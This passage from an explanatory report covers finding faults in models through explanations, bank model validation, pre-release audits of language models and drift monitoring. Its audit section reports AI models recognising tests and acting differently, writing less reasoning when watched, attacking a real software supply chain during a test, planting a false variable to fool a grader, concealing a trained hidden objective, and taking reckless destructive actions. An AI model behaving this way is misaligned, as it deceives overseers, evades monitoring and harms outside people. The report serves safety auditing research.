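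The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
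|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This is slightly overstated, since SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is a neutral rating and would not stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare methods when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some methods may be able to detect it.

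Confirming a suspected fault is therefore much easier than discovering an unknown one. But a reviewer who already suspects the tag can add it to some images and see how the predictions change, which is better evidence than any map. Explanations would be most valuable for discovering unknown faults, but the evidence for them is weakest there. The husky experiment falls between confirmation and discovery, because nobody told the students about the snow but they could see it in the photographs.

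### Automating the search

Some recent methods generate hypotheses automatically. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. Finally, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, a second one checks the rewrites, and the researchers measure how far the predicted probability of the label falls.

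MNLI, one of the datasets tested, contains pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. The method confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns, and that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. So two models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. For sentiment classification, the method found many correlations in the data but none that the classifier exploited.

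UNMASK doesn't use attributions. It can find only patterns that a short program can express. When a text contains several of these patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered. Still, correcting for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test designed so that such shortcuts fail.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use attributions to find shortcuts in audio classifiers. They extract the segments of a recording that best explain each decision, have several audio models describe them, and use a language model to find recurring concepts in the descriptions. A person then judges whether the concepts make sense. In one case, the method revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. Comparing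 many explanations should help reveal shortcuts that seem harmless in any single case.

Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy, which groups explanations, struggled when the features were complex or when very few images contradicted the shortcut. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 models for testing automated methods for images more fairly. The models were deliberately built to show 18 kinds of reliance, including on colour, background and demographic cues.

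Reviewers can also apply attribution to a language model's individual failures, but interpreting the results takes judgement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators sorted such results into three categories. They initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88.2% after discussing the definitions.

Reviewers can also ask the language model what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in its answers: omitting information that influenced the output, and listing information that did not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such self-explanations help to predict how a model will behave, but *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) finds that, for some models, changing the inputs they rated as important did not always change the answer. Self-explanations are a quick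 source of hypotheses, but reviewers still need to test them on altered inputs.

### When methods disagree

Reviewers who compute several explanations often get several answers. This can happen even with the lender's two-input formula. The applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments gets these attributions:

| Method | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
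| Gradient | 0.60 | 0.20 | Debt ratio |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.40 | Missed payments |
| Shapley value | 0.12 | 0.30 | Missed payments |

All three calculations are correct. The gradient measures how much the score would rise per unit of each input. One unit is a very large change in a debt ratio, but it is only one more missed payment. The Shapley value measures how far each input moved this applicant's score from the average.

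For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, and 21 had run into such disagreements. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position in both. In the lender's example, the gradient and the Shapley value have a feature agreement of 1 for the top two features, but a rank agreement of 0.

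One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news stories, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated across individual pixels.

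In a separate study, the researchers asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between explanations in their work. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements, seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five described no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. When shown pairs of conflicting explanations, participants often chose the one that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is particularly bad for finding faults, because the explanation that reveals a model's shortcut is the one that looks wrong.

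*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods means little unless they explain the same output, use the same baseline and change the inputs in the same way. Agreement can also mislead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of removing or strengthening those features. The attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations, but this doesn't guarantee that the explanations are right.

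### How data scientists read the tools

A reviewer can miss a fault by misreading a correct explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model with readable curves, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers asked a question about each of six common problems, most of them planted in the data.

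Participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as poorly written software might do with missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four participants found it suspicious, although the researchers had asked all of them how age related to income. One who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that three categories of employer were one category under different names. Even so, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

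A survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning used the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation measured.

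People using the additive model read its charts more accurately than people using SHAP, which supports the case for readable models. More experienced participants were more sceptical. The survey participants could not explore the data, so they may have done worse than they would at work. However, the 11 data scientists in the first study could explore it and still missed most of the problems.

### Model validation in banks

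Large banks have a formal process for finding faults, called model validation. In the United States, the main guidance from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes SR 26-2 as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

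Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Their work includes comparing predictions with actual outcomes (outcomes analysis) and examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data (assessing conceptual soundness). Validators can assess the underlying theory of some models, but the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others.

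At the lender, validators could start with the white paper that explains why each feature should matter, and check whether the model's attributions fit it. They could also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input and recording how the output changes. Raising the debt ratio by 0.10 raises every applicant's score by 0.06, so an applicant who scored 0.60 would score 0.66 and be refused. With a more complex model, validators would look for sudden jumps in the score, or for a risk that falls as debt rises. Changing one input at a time can miss faults that appear only when several inputs change together, but changing several can produce applicants who could not exist.

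These methods mostly check relationships that someone has already thought of, which is easier than finding ones nobody has considered. The guidance lets each bank choose its methods, so it doesn't specify what a validator should do when two attribution methods disagree. If the bank buys a model, the vendor might withhold the code, data or method, but under the guidance the bank should still come to understand the model's design and performance.

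The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew guidance from 1997 on credit scoring models. Both documents exclude generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use them. Meanwhile, each bank must decide for itself what controls a language model needs.

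## Auditing language models before release

Language model developers can't list and check every relationship they expect the model to have learned, as a bank's validators can for a credit model. A language model accepts any text, and developers can test only a tiny share of what users will type. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If the released model then has 10 million conversations a day, it will give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them.

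Developers aim many tests at situations where they expect trouble, such as when a model has a chance to avoid being shut down. These situations can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Some developers therefore examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour before they release it.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

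Testers noticed this partly because current models write out their reasoning before they act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual practice of having one AI system review another's actions and reasoning text. But models need to write down less than they used to. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

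A model's activations may show that it suspects it is being tested, even when its text never mentions this. Anthropic reported signs of this unstated suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

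It is less clear how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception may appear harmless in a test and act differently after release. But suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

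Auditors can check whether a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested by altering that suspicion inside the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. Deceptive behaviour increased, and by more than in recent earlier models, so the ordinary test results had probably been somewhat too favourable.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's suspicion of being tested to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts every run where the model considered at all that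 it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card, the report on testing published with the model, gives little idea of how far the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the other test results.

### Natural language autoencoders

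Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that turns activations directly into sentences, which neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder does. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. Record the model's activations at one token and one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the network.
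2. Give them to the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages, about 500 tokens in all.
3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original activations from it.
4. Measure the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and use this error to train both copies.

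The error being minimised is

$$E\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the vector of original activations, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of them and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. This resembles the first term in the objective of a sparse autoencoder, with a text in place of the list of active entries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient steps. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

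To judge the result, the researchers compare the autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. The autoencoders in the paper explain between 60% and 80%.

Training fails if it starts from plain copies, because the verbaliser has never received activations in place of a word and so writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This step alone brings the variance explained to 30–40%. However, the descriptions start out as imitations of one model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

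The objective does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

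Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it and rarely named any other foreign language.

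This suggested that the cause might be training examples whose prompts someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess where a user came from. The team searched the training data and found some.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each internal feature affects an output, and found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

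The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less secure because it relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and they may leave things out.

The method also helped explain an incident in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True". The method's descriptions of the model's internal state referred to a presumed grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it, while the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader. Anyone who read the script could see the false variable, so the descriptions mainly added a motive.

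The researchers tested whether descriptions capture something that affects behaviour by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. This is good evidence for that description, but the experiment is fragile. The original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

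### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Researchers can't check a description of what a model suspects against the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and counted the model as suspicious if any of the 50 referred to a test. Another language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

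A transcript counts as suspicious if the grader flags any of its 50 descriptions, so false alarms are a concern. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious by mistake. The researchers therefore compared the tests with 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two of these (4%) were suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of suspicious transcripts was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

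The other two checks gave similar results. The researchers added a vector to the activations, as with persona vectors, to change the strength of the suspicion. The rate rose when they strengthened it and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

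However, the method missed some suspicion. One scenario tests whether the model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 wrote that this might be a test more often than such suspicion appeared in the descriptions. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion was absent even from descriptions taken right next to where the model wrote it. The measure can therefore show which of two tests arouses more suspicion, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

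### Invented details

The verbaliser makes false statements at a substantial rate, and this rate doesn't fall as training continues. For example, its description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. These errors are usually related to the passage's subject, and statements about the general theme are more accurate than names or quotations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two other signs that a statement is true. True statements are more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones does. The second pattern is too noisy to check single statements. The researchers look for repeated themes and treat them as hypotheses to test by other means, as they did with the champagne prompt and the attribution graph.

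They could measure these errors only for statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Statements about what the model believes or intends, which auditors care about most, may be wrong more or less often. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that isn't in the activations. Probes and sparse autoencoders perform much simpler calculations, so they are less capable of adding information this way. Some information may also be hard to put into words. A model trained to misbehave on a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

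The compute required is another limit. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and agent transcripts are often longer, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe.

### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of real models rarely learn what they missed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues made this measurable by training a model with a hidden objective for others to investigate. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited is based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden objective is to do whatever it believes will be rated highly by reward models, which score responses during post-training. It was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share,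 including biases for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. In a second stage, it was trained to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor in this experiment was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various combinations of other tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find odd habits such as the chocolate.

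| Training data that the agent could search | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder | Effect of adding a natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Agents could identify the hidden objective |
| Pretraining data only | No reliable gain | No gain, because search alone did well |
| All training data | No reliable gain | Higher success rate |

In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some of these described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. In an earlier study of the same kind of audit, however, Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder if its training data included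 the invented documents.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. Those with all the data seemed to assume the problem came from post-training and mostly looked there. Those with only pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

The natural language autoencoder's success warrants caution for several reasons. The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what the model had learned from the documents. It was trained on a layer where earlier research had located the relevant feature. A version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never mentioned reward models. The researchers also changed the earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the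 change favours the researchers' method. Finally, the autoencoder helped the agents explain the odd habits they found but did not significantly increase the number they found.

### Can simpler methods find as much?

The best argument for examining a model's internals is that the same behaviour can have different causes. If a model refuses to blackmail an engineer, a tester can't tell from the refusal alone whether it won't blackmail anyone or suspects a test. Backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, pose a similar problem. Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, can rule them out, because a tester would have to guess the trigger.

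But the same authors think interpretability methods should have to beat simple alternatives, and often they don't. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering a language model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than methods that intervene on internals. Auditing is a different task from steering, but a simple method did well there too. In the hidden-objective experiment, searching the pretraining data worked well by itself. A developer can do this because it has its own training data. It is less usual for an auditor to have a model's activations but not its training data, though this is common with open models whose makers publish only the weights.

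Simple methods also revealed problems in the Opus 4.6 audit. Automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results, and the language switches were obvious in the transcripts. Internal evidence then helped to find a cause for each problem. Without that evidence, the faulty translations might have taken much longer to find, since few people would think to search for them.

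The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when the model may suspect a test without saying so. Even then, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a follow-up question, such as asking the model whether the transcript comes from a test, might work. They caution that the question may prompt the model to notice clues it had not put together earlier, and that a deceptive model's answer would be worth little. They did not compare questioning with examining internals, and they note that an ordinary probe might also suffice. Such a comparison would take little work and would show how much the more resource-intensive method adds.

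### Internal evidence in release decisions

Orgad and colleagues count an interpretability result as useful in practice when it leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Anthropic's system cards contain much evidence from model internals, but it is hard to find a release decision that depended on it.

Interpretability has influenced how Anthropic reads its own tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, which would normally make the results more trustworthy. But Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card's warning that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Auditors had found the same thing using natural language autoencoders.

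Interpretability researchers have also taken part in deployment decisions. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic introduced 24 hours of testing before making the model available in its internal agent tools, and interpretability staff were among the reviewers. When the model broke rules, its activations regularly showed representations of rule violation and concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. However, the audit found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

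Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence makes an innocent mistake less likely, which should count against a model. Anthropic still released Mythos 5, having judged its behaviour better than that of most earlier Claude models.

Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" by the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the models' behavior affected the rating more than evidence from their activations did. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating but describes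 the company's risk assessments as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. Outsiders can't tell whether any internal finding would delay a release unless the developer states in advance which findings would.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning much harder to monitor than before, and that Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Written reasoning is the main alternative to evidence from a model's internals, so these findings make internal evidence more valuable.

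The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because models can recognise tests, testing before release can no longer be the main safeguard, however well developers do it. It says developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

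## Monitoring deployed models

Until outcomes are known, the people who run a predictive model can monitor only its inputs, its outputs and the explanations of those outputs. A lender that issues a three-year loan may not know for three years whether its model was right about the borrower, and it never finds out about an applicant it refused because of the model's score.

Drift can be a change in the inputs or a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes both in models that predict loan approval. In one case, a financial institution stopped requiring applicants to state their age, so some live records lacked a feature that every training record had. In the other, interest rates fell after training. The same income could then support a larger loan, and the model rejected more applicants than it should have.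 Amazon's software detected the missing ages from the inputs alone, but it needed true outcomes to detect the effect of interest rates.

Without outcomes, no monitoring method can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A deployed model is a fixed formula, so the distributions of its predictions and attributions stay the same too. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring inputs, and adds that some changes in the inputs are harmless.

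### False alarms from input drift

A common measure of input drift in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of live applicants in each bin, $p_k$, with the share in the training data, $q_k$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose 50% of past borrowers had a low debt ratio, 30% a medium one and 20% a high one, while this month's applicants are split 30%, 30% and 40%. The population stability index (PSI) is then 0.24, with 0.10 coming from the low bin, 0.14 from the high bin and nothing from the medium bin. Many teams raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2.

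Some alarms are due to chance. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on about 12 days with 150 records, fewer than two with 200, and none with 300. At 50 records, each bin should hold five records, and chance alone often changes that number by two or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

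Watching more features creates more chances for a false alarm. If a team monitors 100 features and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the team will get one false alarm a day on average. Singh warns that engineers who see too many alarms start to ignore them or switch them off.

Other alarms respond to real changes in features that barely affect the model. To reduce these, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, weight the drift in each feature, $s_i$, by the feature's importance to the model, $w_i$:

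$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

A team can weight each feature's drift score by the feature's importance to the model, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose features A, B and C have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the team raises an alarm when total drift exceeds 0.25. If only C drifts, with a score of 0.9, the weighted total is 0.18 and there is no alarm. The same drift in A alone gives a total of 0.45, which raises an alarm. An unweighted average would be 0.30 in both cases and would raise an alarm each time.

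Soukup and colleagues tried this on a year of encrypted internet traffic, which a model sorted by the service that produced it. Without retraining, weighting cut the number of alarms from 335 to 191. When each alarm triggered retraining, weighting made little difference. There were 33 alarms with weights and 28 without, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 either way.

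Weighting by importance makes sense, but the drop from 335 to 191 alarms is weak evidence that it removes the right ones, because the study did not count how many were false. Some of the alarms that disappeared may have been justified, since a change in the network's monitoring equipment in March made the original model inaccurate for the rest of the year.

### Attribution drift

Another approach is to monitor the attributions themselves. If a feature that hardly mattered in training now has a large influence on predictions, something about the inputs has probably changed, and the model may be working in conditions it did not learn from. SageMaker Clarify, the part of Amazon's machine learning service that computes SHAP values, compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in training data. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score best known from judging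 search results:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $f_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. The logarithm gives the top positions more weight. If the ranking has not changed, the score is 1. According to Amazon's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the software raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

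Suppose the training attributions of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2.

| Live order | Sum for the live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 + 0.189 + 0.1 = 0.789 | 1 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.3 + 0.315 + 0.1 = 0.715 | 0.91 | No |
| C, A, B | 0.2 + 0.315 + 0.15 = 0.665 | 0.84 | Yes |

Swapping the top two features doesn't trigger an alert here, but moving the least important feature to the top does. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) explains that the penalty for a swap depends on how far apart the two features' attributions were originally, so two features with nearly equal attributions can change places with little effect on the score. This avoids some pointless alerts.

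The live attributions affect the NDCG score only through their order. If they became 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the model would rely almost entirely on A, but the NDCG would still be 1. Nigenda and colleagues suggest that attribution drift can give early warning of a loss of accuracy. Their evaluation covers retraining, bias alarms and computing overhead, but it doesn't measure how often an alert at an NDCG of 0.90 would be right.

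Rankings can also stay almost the same while inputs change a lot. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system in which the PSI for revolving credit utilisation, the share of available credit that borrowers were using, reached 0.33 in 2018. The SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 were still almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. A team that compared only the rankings would have had no reason to investigate, although the PSI was high enough to prompt an investigation. *CredWise* cautions that neither result shows whether the model was getting worse.

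### Tests of explanation-based detection

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether SHAP rankings change when a model starts to fail. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, then added noise to the test data or rescaled it. For one dataset, they also used real drift between 2017–2019 and 2020. They compared the change in SHAP rankings with several other signals, including whether a classifier could tell old inputs from new ones, which would show that the inputs had drifted.

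On a synthetic dataset, noise lowered a random forest's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, but the top five features and their order stayed the same. In another experiment, altering age and race in data on criminal defendants raised the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives classified as positive) from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. The SHAP ranking barely reflected the change, partly because age was never among the top five features.

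Not all of SHAP's apparent failures are real ones. When the researchers added noise to data from a consumer spending survey, the classifier detected drift in every batch, while the SHAP ranking barely moved and the random forest's AUROC stayed at 0.87. The stable ranking was arguably the better guide to whether the model still worked. The researchers' combined system raised an alert in all 22 of their main comparisons, but all 22 included drift, so the results don't show how often the system would raise false alarms, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

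Attributions retain some of the information that a ranking loses. *Explanation Shift* (2023) trains a classifier to distinguish attributions on old data from attributions on new data. Because Shapley values add up to the prediction, any change in the distribution of predictions must also change the distribution of attributions, but the distribution of attributions can change without changing the distribution of predictions. Suppose the average applicant's debt ratio rises by 0.10, which adds 0.06 to the lender's score, while average missed payments fall by 0.3, which subtracts 0.06. The average score stays the same, but the average attributions change.

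*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) later found that this approach detected shifts better than methods that use only inputs, one of which failed completely on one task. Comparing the distributions of old and new predictions worked almost as well. The deployed model already produces predictions, so it makes sense for a team to monitor those first and add attributions if it needs to know which features are involved.

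Some methods try to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) estimates which shifted features are affecting a model's performance, without using true outcomes. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) proposes a per-feature statistical test for model drift, because inputs can shift without causing it.

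### Attributing the model's errors

Once outcomes arrive, a team can measure errors directly, but a rise in errors doesn't identify its cause. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that watch a model's errors over time. Even after the researchers adjusted them to avoid false alarms on unchanged data, they raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted. Such an alarm implies that the team should retrain the model, which was the wrong response in that case. Two of the detectors gave false alarms on unchanged data at every setting.

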